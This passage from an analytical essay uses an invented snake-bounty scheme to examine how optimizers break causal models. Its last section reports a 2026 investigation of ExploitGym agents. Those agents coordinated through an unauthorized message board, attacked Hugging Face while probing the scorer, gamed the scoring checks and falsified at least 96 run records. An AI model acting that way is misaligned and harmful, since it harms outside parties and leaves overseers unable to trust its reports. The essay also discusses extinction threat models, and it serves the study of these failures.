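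The official can end up in the same position after his bad season. Suppose he adopts the altered equations, in which hunting causes the extra snakes. By these equations, the best bounty is 3 coins, which will leave 700 wild snakes. He pays 3 coins and finds 700. A hunting ban with the bounty at 5 coins would prove the equations wrong, but they predict that it would leave 1,000 wild snakes, so he never tries it.

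Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent always reaches a steady state if chance plays no part and the agent's system covers the true model. This is because each change of belief discards at least one model, and the number of models is finite. The agent may still hold a false model in that state.

When outcomes are random, the agent may never settle on one model. In another of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses left or right. One model says that right succeeds 75 percent of the time and left 50 percent, and a second model says the reverse. In truth, both succeed half the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, it sees the success rate that the second model predicts, so it comes to believe that model and switches to left. Left's success rate matches the first model, so the agent eventually switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Both models allow either outcome, so no observation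 forces the agent to consider a third.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

An official who does discover the farms may find that his goal is no longer clear. He wanted few wild snakes, and when he chose that goal, every snake in the scrub had hatched there. At 5 coins, the scrub holds 500 snakes that hatched in the wild and 400 that escaped from farms. If escaped snakes count as wild, the office does best to pay 3 coins. If they don't, raising the bounty always helps, even though at 6 coins the scrub holds 1,000 snakes, 400 of them wild.

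An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that when an agent replaces its ontology, its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. For example, a programmer might define a goal in terms of the movement of atoms, and the agent might then adopt quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects.

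His method translates each new state into old ones. U gives the value of each old state, and φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is the average of U over that distribution. Choosing φ is difficult. He suggests that it should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels, and that if the models are nearly identical, φ should nearly match them state for state.

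To make this precise, he uses models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a matrix T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. A second map, φ⁻¹, translates old states into new ones. The agent should be able to predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, taking the action there, and translating the result back, so φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Observations should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same conditions apply in the other direction. A program searches for the two maps that minimize the total mismatch.

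He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The search started from ten random points and found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The best one matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, which seems sensible.

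But the best map split the middle cell almost evenly between the two inner cells of the old corridor, at 0.503 and 0.496. This doesn't matter if the goal is to reach the right end, but if the goal were to stay in the left half, the middle cell would have a value of about one half, and the map would not determine whether standing there achieves the goal. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models.

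In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) identify concepts that do carry over. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a natural latent if the two observations are independent once its value is known, and if each observation alone is enough to work out its value. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions for two separate parts of a gas at equilibrium. Wentworth and Lorell prove that an agent can be sure of translating its variable into any other such agent's terms exactly when the variable is a natural latent. Two natural latents for the same observations carry the same information.

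Suppose two teams survey the scrub independently and accurately. The total number of snakes is then approximately a natural latent, because either count reveals it and the teams' errors are unrelated. The number that hatched in the wild is not a natural latent if the surveyors can't tell those snakes from escaped ones. The official therefore has some reason to expect "snakes in the scrub" to keep its meaning in later models, but this doesn't show whether that was what the office cared about. The theorem also requires both models to predict the same observations, and the official's old and new models do so only up to 3 coins. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent.

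An agent could avoid translation by defining its goal in terms of its observations, which don't change when its model does. The office, for example, could decide to care only about the number in the survey report. De Blanc rejects this approach because observations are only a proxy for the state of the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate them.

### Blocking one route at a time

Even an office with a clear goal may find that each repair to its rules leads the contractors to a new route. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), made a general argument about this in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on a website that explains ideas in the field. The argument has three premises:

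- The optimizer chooses actions by their results, so if someone blocks one action, its search may find a similar one that achieves the same thing.
- The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the actions close to the blocked one.
- The designers can't state exactly what they value, so they can't simply tell the optimizer to avoid everything bad.

An optimizer will probably respond to a ban by taking the most similar action that the ban doesn't cover. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. When they penalize every drug on the official schedule, it starts to design a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer heroin, then advertising it. After the last patch it seems to behave well, until it becomes capable enough to alter people's brains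 so that they produce opiates themselves.

The argument doesn't apply where one of its premises is false. In tic-tac-toe, anyone can list all nine squares and check that no other square works like the center. Chess is too large for such a list, but its rules define a win exactly, so programmers don't need to keep adding patches to specify which positions count as success.

Suppose the police close every farm in the snake district. The official's best graph sets F to zero and predicts 500 wild snakes at 5 coins. But the contractors rent land across the river, where each snake costs half a coin more to rear and transport, and half of the snakes escape into the district's scrub on the way to the office. With the rearing costs given earlier, the contractors now breed 400 snakes instead of 800 and earn a profit of 100 coins instead of 400. The season ends with 700 heads and 700 wild snakes. The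 graph was right about the farms it included, but it missed the 200 extra wild snakes because it had no variable for farms across the river.

The ban still did some good, since there would have been 900 wild snakes without it. If the land across the river had cost a full coin more per snake, breeding there would have made no profit and the ban would have worked. How much harm the next route does therefore depends on how quickly the optimizer's returns fall as it moves away from the blocked one, which the three premises don't determine.

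Paul, a commenter on the page, largely agreed with the argument but doubted that anyone would build an AI that maximizes something subject to a list of exceptions, because such a design looks bound to fail. He took the argument as a reason to build systems that do not maximize an explicitly defined goal. The page's author replied that the alternatives Paul had in mind would probably maximize something too, once someone had worked out their details.

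Another reply is that the optimizer could learn the general rule behind the patches. After the office has banned farms in the district and farms across the river, a cooperative contractor could work out that the office doesn't want to pay for bred snakes at all, and wouldn't need a third ban on breeding them in cellars. People often generalize from examples this way, and machine learning systems can too.

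This reply would weaken the second premise, because the designers would no longer have to describe every nearby action themselves. But more than one rule fits any set of patches. The contractors could equally well infer from the two bans that they must not breed snakes where the police might look. The optimizer must also want to follow the intended rule, and contractors who only want the bounty have no reason to. The reply is more promising for a machine whose goals the designers can shape than for contractors who already have their own.

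### What a rich enough model would need

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model must contain before anyone can use it to study an optimizer that can take routes nobody has listed. They ask this about the extreme claim that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if pursued far enough. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but break down one argument for it and ask what a model needs for each step to be possible.

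They illustrate the method with the argument that a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. We can't test this argument with a model in which the Moon stands still, however accurate the model is otherwise.

Their argument about extinction says that people will specify their values imperfectly, that a powerful optimizer with a flawed goal has reason to take the world apart for resources, that people would not survive this, and that restrictions on the optimizer would fail. The bounty model lacks most of what is needed to test an argument of this kind:

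| What the model must include | Does the bounty model include it? |
|---|---|
| Things that people care about are not basic elements of the model | No, W is a basic variable |
| An agent can modify or dismantle almost anything | No, nobody can burn the ledger |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | No |
| At least one of these four: | |
| – other agents or strong optimizing processes respond flexibly | No, the clerk and the police follow fixed rules |
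| – the agent can copy itself | No |
| – all constraints on the agent exist inside the environment | No, nobody can bribe the clerk |
| – the environment has dynamics that the agent's designer didn't know about | Partly, since the official didn't know about breeding |

They add that the modeler must at least have tried to represent the real situation with reasonable accuracy. The bounty example doesn't meet this condition either, because it is invented.

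For rigorous theory, they also want the model to be formally solvable, which means that an outstanding team of experts could find nearly optimal strategies for the goals in question and prove them nearly optimal. The bounty model easily meets this condition. A short calculation gives the contractors' most profitable number of snakes, and the office's best bounty is 3 coins.

The model is easy to solve because it leaves a lot out. If the clerk's refusal to accept farm heads is a fixed rule, the contractors' best response follows from one equation. If the clerk is a person inside the model, a proof must also cover the contractors bribing him, deceiving him or getting him replaced. If they can alter anything, it must also cover changes to the ledger, the survey and the office. And if "wild snake" is not a basic variable, the experts first have to say which arrangements of matter count as one.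 Kovarik and colleagues report that none of their example environments that meet these conditions is formally solvable.

Unknown dynamics don't rule out a proof in the same way. Someone can build an environment, hide part of it from the agent's designer, and still work out the best strategy. Readers of the bounty example are in the builder's position, because they knew about the farms before the official did. In a real district, nobody has the full description needed to write the proof.

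Kovarik and colleagues conclude that if AI poses a risk of extinction, current scientific methods may be unable to detect it. Theory may need models too complex to solve, and experiments may require building the dangerous systems first. They offer this as a possibility and do not prove it. They also suggest that researchers might split the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. For example, people in an office who worry only about snakes would need a much less demanding model than someone who worries about extinction.

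### Incomplete graphs and graphs that nobody can certify

These arguments support only the conclusion that, in an open domain, the official has no way to certify that his list of variables is complete. They don't show that every causal graph fails. A graph with the right variables describes each of the seasons above, and the official might have listed farms from the start because he had read about them. In a small closed domain such as tic-tac-toe, he could even prove that his list was complete.

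A good fit with the data does not show that a list of variables is complete. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) give an example in which people with an MBA earn more only because ability and social skills affect both education and earnings. A business school wants to persuade an employee that the degree itself raises pay, so it draws attention to a third variable, work experience. Experience is unrelated to education in general, but the two are related among people with the same earnings. Only one acyclic graph of these three variables fits this pattern, and in it both education and experience raise earnings. The employee has complete and accurate data on all three variables, but the graph is wrong because it omits ability and social skills.

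The mistake is harder to correct than to make. Education and earnings are still correlated among people of equal ability, because social skills affect both, so an employer who tells the employee only about ability leaves some of the correlation unexplained. Burkovskaya and Starkov show that ruling out a direct link between two correlated variables requires revealing enough other variables to account for all of the correlation, while one or two well-chosen variables are often enough to establish a link. They also find that data on new variables can refute a model only if the model gets some causal link wrong. If it only leaves variables out, such data will never reveal the omission.

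Experiments can do better. If the office set bounties at random in many districts, it could measure their effect on wild snakes without listing any other causes. It would learn about breeding from the districts that paid 5 coins. But the results would hold only for the bounties it had tried and the ideas the contractors had come up with by then.

An official who can't certify his graph can still allow for surprises. Halpern and colleagues extend their model to an agent that knows it may be missing something but doesn't know what. For each action, the agent estimates the probability ξ that it won't be able to explain the result, and it assigns a single value v* to all such results. The value of the action is then ξv* plus (1 − ξ) times the value its current models predict.

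Suppose the official cares only about the number of wild snakes this season and guesses that a surprise would leave 1,200. His original model predicts 700 at 3 coins, where he expects no surprises, and 500 at 5 coins. If he thinks a surprise at 5 coins is 30 percent likely, he expects 0.3 × 1,200 + 0.7 × 500 = 710 wild snakes and keeps the bounty at 3. He makes the right choice without having thought of farms. If he thought a surprise was only 10 percent likely, he would expect 570 and raise the bounty to 5. The framework takes both ξ and v* as given, so the decision depends on his guess about how likely he is to have missed something.

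## Does the causal structure change, or only the description of it?

People can agree on every number in the bounty case and still disagree about whether the causal structure changed at 5 coins. Defenders of a large fixed graph think the causes in the district never changed and the official's coarse graph left something out. Supporters of a variable graph answer that nobody forecasts the effects of a bounty from the laws of physics. If every model the office could use has to change, they say, the change is real for the office's purposes.

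The two sides have different levels of detail in mind. The theory of causal abstraction describes when a coarse causal model agrees with a detailed one, and it can show how an optimizer breaks that agreement.

### Two routes to the same answer

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) compare a detailed and a coarse model of the same system. A function τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, for example by adding or averaging variables. A second function, ω, turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. The models agree if intervening in the detailed model and then applying τ always gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention with ω and then intervening in the coarse model.

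Calculating a heated gas's pressure from the motion of every particle should give the same answer as calculating it directly from the temperature. But predicting heart disease from total cholesterol can give a different answer from predicting it from the two kinds that make up the total, one harmful and one protective. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so when researchers treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, their experiments contradicted each other.

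The number of snake heads has the same defect. Let G be the number of heads from farms. The same number of bred snakes escape, so the detailed equations are H = K + G and W = 1000 − K + G. Suppose a governor sees only H and W, and uses the coarse model W = 1000 − H.

| What the contractors do | Heads H | Wild snakes W | Governor's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 200, farm none | 200 | 800 | 800 |
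| Kill 300, farm none | 300 | 700 | 700 |
| Kill 200, farm 100 heads | 300 | 900 | 700 |

The governor's model is exact as long as contractors only hunt snakes. Once they farm them, no equation for W in terms of H alone can be right, because there can be either 700 or 900 wild snakes when H is 300 heads.

*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) gives a general condition for when a coarse intervention has a definite effect in linear models where each small unit has its own effect and the coarse model tracks only weighted averages. If people can change the units in any combination, the coarse intervention has a definite effect only when all the units' effects are equal. If people can only shift every unit by the same amount, the coarse intervention always has a definite effect, equal to the weighted average of the units' effects.

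Each hunted head lowers W by 1 and each farmed head raises it by 1, so the average effect of extra heads on W depends on the proportion of each. Above 3 coins, each extra coin brings 100 more hunted heads and 200 more farmed ones, so W rises by 100 for 300 extra heads, which is the slope of one third that appeared when the bounty went too high. The slope changed because the contractors combined hunting and farming in a new proportion, while killing a snake and letting one escape had the same effects as before.

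This supports the defenders of a fixed graph, since the detailed equations held throughout. But it shows why the governor can't treat the change as only a change in description. His model's predictions were correct for every action anyone had taken, then became wrong after the contractors found a new one.

### Agreement depends on a list of permitted actions

Rubenstein and colleagues point out that each of their examples is exact only for the interventions they allow, and that allowing more would break the agreement between the models. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes 99 voters in three groups of 33. A campaign can run one or both of two advertisements, and all members of a group respond the same way. A coarse model that tracks only each group's total works for the advertisements, but it can't represent an action that changes a single voter's vote, so a campaign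 that bribed individual voters would be acting outside the model.

In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the detailed model contains an object's mass, speed and height, and the coarse model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Doubling the mass doubles both energies. But any pair of energies is possible at a given mass, with the right speed and height, so their rule translates setting the mass into no intervention on the coarse model, which then predicts no change. They restore agreement by allowing only interventions that set mass, speed and height together.

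That restriction is reasonable for a physicist who knows which experiments people will run. It is much less safe against an optimizer, because removing an action from the list does not prevent anyone from taking it. Beckers and Halpern also define a stricter relation, strong abstraction, which must cover every intervention on the coarse variables. Even strong abstraction does not constrain detailed actions that have no coarse counterpart, such as bribing one voter.

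### Equations that have no direction

In these examples the detailed model has its own arrows, but some relations have none until someone decides what to hold fixed. The gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas at rest, where R is a constant. Heating a gas from 300 to 600 kelvin in a rigid tank doubles its pressure, while the same heating under a freely moving piston doubles its volume. The equation is the same in both cases, and the container determines which variable responds.

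*Causal Mechanism-based Model Constructions* (Lu, Druzdzel and Leong, 2000) gives an example from a university planning model. The student-faculty ratio equals the number of students divided by the number of faculty. If the university sets both numbers, the ratio is an effect, and admitting more students has no influence on hiring. Suppose a planner then fixes the ratio at 10, to advertise it, and lets the number of faculty vary. Now 1,000 extra students lead to 100 extra faculty, and the arrow between the ratio and the faculty has reversed, although only the planner's choice of what to fix has changed.

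A defender of a fixed graph can reasonably reply that the arrow seemed to reverse only because one variable stood for both the target ratio and the actual ratio. The planner can't set the actual ratio directly. She sets a target and hires until the university meets it. With separate variables for the two ratios, one arrow runs from the target to the number of faculty and another from the number of faculty to the actual ratio. A switch can record whether a target is in force, and no arrow reverses.

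An arrow can also reverse without anyone adopting a new policy. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) start from the actions people can take on a system. They propose that X causes Y if every available action either changes X but preserves its relation to Y, or preserves X but changes that relation.

In their example, a hutch holds 10 rabbits with plenty of food, and each eats 100 grams, for a total of 1,000. Adding 10 more rabbits raises the total to 2,000 but leaves each rabbit's share at 100, while giving the rabbits an appetizer raises both the share and the total. By the proposed definition, the share causes the total. If there are only 600 grams of food, adding 10 rabbits leaves the total at 600 and cuts the share from 60 grams to 30, while providing more food raises both. By the same definition, the total now causes the share. In both cases, the total equals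 the share times the number of rabbits.

On this account, an optimizer can change causal structure just by gaining a new kind of action. This is the clearest formal support for the view that the structure itself changes. Janzing and Garrido Mejia intend the account for abstract quantities, such as economic indices, where it is unclear what would count as intervening on them. They accept that in some technical devices the wiring can settle the question.

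### Storing a relation without an arrow

Kalinin proposes storing a relation like the gas law in a model without arrows. He calls such a relation a "causal zero" and lists which of its variables people can fix and which the equation can be solved for. When someone intervenes, the modeler names a driver (the variable that the person fixes) and a target (the variable that responds). The relation then becomes an ordinary structural equation for the target, with arrows from all its other variables. The modeler has to name both because one equation can determine only one unknown. Causal constraints models also store undirected relations and specify when those relations hold, but they don't turn a relation into an equation for a chosen target.

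The office's spending M follows a relation of this kind, M = B × H, where B is the bounty and H is the number of heads. At 5 coins a head, the season's spending is 4,500 coins. The office can set the bounty and let spending depend on the number of heads, or it can set aside 4,500 coins and divide them equally among the heads. If the contractors correctly anticipate the payment per head, and each is too small to affect it, both schemes pay 5 coins a head and end with 900 heads and 900 wild snakes. No one could then tell from the season's figures which scheme the office used.

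A hunting ban has different effects under the two schemes. With a posted bounty of 5 coins, there are 400 heads and 1,400 wild snakes, as before. With the pot, fewer heads mean a higher payment for each, which encourages more breeding. The payment settles at about 6.5 coins, with 695 heads and 1,695 wild snakes.

Under Kalinin's conditions, making a variable the target gives an ordinary acyclic model only if no chain of arrows already runs from it to another variable in the relation. The bounty already affects the number of heads, so making it the target creates a cycle, and the official needs a cyclic model. Kalinin also warns that solving an accounting identity for one of its terms is usually only bookkeeping, but here the office's rule for dividing the pot provides a real mechanism.

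He suggests testing whether a relation is undirected by fixing its variables one at a time. Setting a gas's volume changes its pressure, and setting its pressure changes its volume. But burning 100 heads in the office doesn't change how many snakes were killed, so the relation between kills and heads has a direction.

Kalinin models a gas with a simplified equation in which the pressure changes at the rate α(nRT/V − P), where α sets the speed. If someone halves the volume at a constant temperature, nRT/V doubles at once and the pressure rises towards it. During this time, the change in volume is causing the pressure to change. Once the pressure settles, only PV = nRT remains, and the final state doesn't show which variable caused the other to change.

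This is also how he answers Pearl's argument that a modeler can always go to a deeper level of directed equations. He agrees, identifies the deeper level with equations of change like this one, and treats the undirected relation as a summary of their resting states. On his account, the fixed description and the changing one can both be correct. But a modeler still has to say in advance which variables people can fix, and the method doesn't predict which of those variables an optimizer will choose to fix.

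### When the equations stay the same

The formalism of Willig and colleagues, in which the state of a machine records the current type of each arrow, might suggest that a new state always means new equations. They give a counterexample in which a person's stress feeds on itself. Let s be the stress level, from 0 to 1, and x the stress from outside. At each step, the model adds x/2 to s, caps the sum at 1 and takes 95 percent of it:

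- d = 0.95 × (s + x/2)
- new s = 0.5 + 1.01 × (1/(1 + e^(7.5 − 15d)) − 0.5)

The second equation is an S-shaped curve. It lowers the stress when d is below 0.5 and raises it when d is above 0.5. For someone who starts at 0.2 and faces outside stress only in the first step, the equations give:

| Outside stress in step 1 | s after step 1 | s after step 2 | s after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
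| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the strongest shock, the stress stays high even after its outside cause is gone. Willig and colleagues classify the effect of stress on itself as suppressing at low levels and reinforcing at high ones, so the shock changes the arrow's type without changing either equation. They conclude that in this system the machine's state is only a descriptive label. Nobody can switch the label to "suppressing" and leave the stress at 1, because under the same equations stress at that level still reinforces itself.

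They also imagine a drug that would change an equation by making the effect suppressing at every level. The difference matters for treatment. Suppose a long rest brings one patient's stress back down to 0.2, while another patient recovers on the drug. Another shock of strength 1 would return the rested patient to permanent stress, but the patient on the drug would recover.

Breeding resembles the shock if the contractors always followed the same profit-maximizing rule, because under that rule farms appear only when the bounty is above 3 coins. If the contractors learned to rear snakes more cheaply, breeding also resembles the drug, and lowering the bounty to its old level might not restore the old results.

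### Whether anyone could use the detailed model

None of these cases rules out a detailed model whose equations never change, but they don't prove that one exists for a real district, because they are small examples with stipulated equations. Most physicists would expect the same laws to govern the district before and after the farms, and the argument is consistent with that.

Such a model would be very hard to use. Rubenstein and colleagues put the number of particles in a litre of gas at about 10²². Storing one eight-byte number for each would take 80 billion terabytes, and the office would still have to compute how the particles move. It would also have to choose its own function from arrangements of particles to the number of wild snakes. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that there is no such thing as a "correct" model, and ask only whether two models of the same system are consistent.

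It is also easy to get a fixed model by adding a switch that keeps the old equations in one position and replaces them with something arbitrary in the other. Beckers and Halpern show that the definition by Rubenstein and colleagues would accept such a model as a coarser version of the original. They reject it because the extra switch position corresponds to nothing in the detailed system. If an official added a switch marked "something else happens", the graph would fit any future season, so it couldn't be used to predict one.

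In its more useful form, the fixed view is advice to model the system in one more level of detail. The governor could repair his model by counting hunted and farmed heads separately, without modeling particles. But how much detail he needs depends on what the contractors can do, so a model detailed enough for one group may be too coarse for a more inventive one.

### Telling a missing variable from a changed mechanism

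An official whose forecast failed wants to know whether he left out a variable or a mechanism changed. Suppose he pays 5 coins per head, counts 500 kills and receives 900 heads. The extra 400 might come from farms, or the contractors might be cutting four of every five heads in half and passing off each half as a whole head. If he closes the farms and keeps the bounty at 5, he should receive 500 heads under the first explanation and 900 under the second.

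*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses a more general test for omitted causes. The experimenter changes the detailed variables that the coarse model leaves out and makes no coarse intervention. If the coarse results shift, the model has omitted a cause. The test works well in a simulation, where the experimenter can change every variable. In the district, the official can change only the variables he knows about, so he could run the test on farms only after thinking of them.

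A changed mechanism should also persist when the official returns every known variable to its old value, as with the patient on the drug. But a hidden variable can have the same effect. Contractors who still own pens from an earlier season will breed snakes at bounties that once produced no farms, and an official who doesn't know about the pens will think the contractors' decision rule has changed. A defender of the fixed view can describe any changed mechanism this way, by supposing that some unlisted variable has a new value. So the test can decide between two specific explanations, but it can't rule out every hidden variable.

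Even a specific test needs a rule about which real actions count as which interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, and A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When he tries again and A stays the same, she takes this as proof that she was right. Her reasoning is circular, because it would protect the opposite theory just as well. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, no experiment can refute any causal model that fits the data from before the intervention.

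The official could save his first graph in the same way, by saying that the season at 5 coins was never a test of raising the bounty because the contractors also intervened on heads and wild snakes. To rule this out, the office has to decide beforehand what counts as an intervention on the bounty alone. It might define this as posting a new price and doing nothing else, and count whatever the contractors do in response as an effect of the price. Under that rule, the 900 wild snakes refute the original graph, and the official can then test whether farms explain them.

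## Can the optimizer's routes be foreseen? What the recorded cases show

The official could have tested for farms before raising the bounty, but only if someone had suggested them. How often people foresee an optimizer's routes is a factual question. A few engineers and investigators have described routes that surprised a system's designers, and we can use their reports to compare the causal graph the designers assumed with the one the optimizer used.

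### Circuits that used more than their wiring

The oldest detailed cases come from evolved hardware, in which a program designs electronic circuits by trial and error. It starts with random circuits, scores each one, and copies the better ones with small random changes to make the next generation. The program contains no knowledge of electronics, so any surprising route comes only from random variation and the score.

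Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip with internal connections that software can change. He worked with a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, where 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and which neighbors it took input from. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, ideally by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, and a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times less than the tones take to repeat. "Many people thought this would not be possible," Thompson writes.

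The program kept 50 circuits at a time and tried each one on the real chip for five seconds. The score was the difference between the circuit's average outputs for the two tones. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the program run for about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials.

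A designer's graph of this chip has an arrow from one cell to another only where a wire joins them. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used what amounts to a series of hard interventions. A program held a random cell's output at 0 or 1, ran the circuit again, and left the cell that way if performance did not drop. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, but holding them constant still hurt performance. One sent its result to no other cell, and holding it constant caused a large drop in performance.

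The real graph therefore had arrows that the wiring diagram lacked. Thompson's interventions showed that these arrows existed. He thought they probably ran between neighboring parts, through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

An expert could have listed these arrows in general terms. Engineers know that nearby components disturb each other, and Thompson used a real chip so that circuits could exploit physical effects that a simulation leaves out. A 10 by 10 square has 180 pairs of adjacent cells, so a list of every possible hidden influence between neighbors would contain 360 arrows, one in each direction for each pair. But no one could have learned from the list which few arrows would matter, or that a circuit could use them to tell two tones apart.

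Six years later, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described circuits that used something outside the board altogether. The aim was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls steadily, in this case 25,000 times a second. It had to work with ten transistors and without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Ten transistors almost never oscillate by chance, and preliminary trials that rewarded only oscillation gave the program nothing to build on. The experimenters therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. They took 20 readings over two milliseconds and used this score:

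- if f is 60 hertz or less, score = a
- if f is above 60 hertz, score = a + k × (lowest frequency/highest frequency) × (target − |target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency and k is a constant of the measuring equipment. The second part is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. The experimenters had foreseen that the 50-hertz hum of British mains electricity might pass for oscillation, and the 60-hertz limit closed that route.

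Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with the printed tracks on the board acting as an aerial. The signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that a measurement took, long enough to earn the reward.

The experimenters assumed a graph in which the switch settings determined the circuit's behavior, which in turn determined the output and the score. The real graph had another variable, the radio signal, with an arrow to the output. As with the farmed heads, the proxy increased through a causal path that did not include the goal.

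This route was easier to foresee than the hidden arrows on Thompson's chip. Someone who had thought of mains hum could also have asked about other stray signals, and electronics engineers know that computers emit radio waves. The 60-hertz limit blocked one source of interference but not the others, so the result is a small example of the nearest unblocked strategy.

Other effects in the same laboratory were harder to guess. Some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave them a path to zero volts. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory filtered its power supply. An engineer might well have listed the oscilloscope, since measuring instruments often affect the circuits they measure, but probably would not have listed the soldering iron.

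This case can support both the first and the fourth view. When the experimenters added the oscilloscope to a simulation as a simple resistance, the simulated circuit worked, so one more variable was enough to repair the model. They also simulated the oscillators that reached the target, with all the stray capacitance they expected the physical circuit to have, but these simulated circuits still failed to oscillate. The experimenters could not complete the list of relevant variables even with the finished circuit in front of them.

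Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can never produce a truly new sensor, because its programmer has to specify beforehand which outside influences can reach the circuit. They compare their radio with a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask ran a current between electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution. Iron threads grew where the current was strong and dissolved where it stopped. He trained the device by supplying more current when its behavior was closer to what he wanted, and in about half a day it could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz tone.

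The radio waves were already in the laboratory, but Pask's threads did not exist until they grew. A model with one variable for each thread would have needed new variables during the experiment. Pask still knew that sound would affect the output, because he was rewarding the dish for responding to it. People can sometimes foresee a route in general terms without foreseeing the parts it will involve.

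### Separate runs that became one system

The programs that evolved these circuits couldn't plan, but the AI agents in the main recent case could. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents (language models that act by themselves over many steps) on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them, investigated what the agents did instead and described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

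OpenAI intended the runs to be isolated. On that assumption, each run has its own graph, in which the task affects the agent's actions and the actions affect the score. No arrow connects the runs, so nothing one agent learns can help the next.

But the agents all installed software from the same internal repository, where they could see traces of each other's activity. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these targets looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board in the repository. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

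Let Aᵢ stand for the actions of agent i and M for the contents of the board. The real graph adds:

- a new shared variable, M
- an arrow from Aᵢ to M for every agent that posted
- an arrow from M to Aᵢ for every agent that read the board

These arrows form a loop, because a message led other agents to try something, and their results went back to the board and led to further attempts. The arrows also make each active agent an indirect cause of what the others did. Connecting all 1,200 runs directly would take about 1.44 million arrows, but with M in the graph 2,400 are enough. A reviewer therefore has to think of only one variable to include all the influences between runs.

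The loop's effects are visible in individual runs. METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that 9 had received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. Some agents took risks that were likely to make them fail their own task, to learn something useful to the others. An analyst who assumed the runs were separate could not have explained this, because in a causal graph based on that assumption, an agent's actions affect only its own score.

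The agents also changed a mechanism, the link between what an agent did and the record of its run. Investigators normally treat that record as accurate. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records, METR found that an agent had made the record differ from what had really happened. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

The agents' own graph was also mistaken. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the flag for any task, which, as far as METR understands, would have been enough to pass. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. Much of their joint work went into getting around this check, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Because the agents already had what they needed, a reviewer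 who knew the scorer perfectly would have had little reason to expect the attack unless she also predicted their mistake about the scorer.

The first step was much easier to foresee. METR understands that the repository was not built to keep its users' activity separate, so a reviewer who asked what the runs had in common should have identified the repository quickly. Several researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. If the people who planned the July runs knew about those boards, they could have listed the arrow from that knowledge alone.

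Listing the arrow would not have revealed its consequences. A reviewer might have expected a few stray messages and judged them harmless. Closing the board might not have been enough, because some agents also exchanged files through outside services and other parts of the repository. But these channels carried only a small share of the traffic, and the agents might never have organized themselves without the main board. The investigation can't settle whether they would have, because most of the records came from a search for runs that had used that board.

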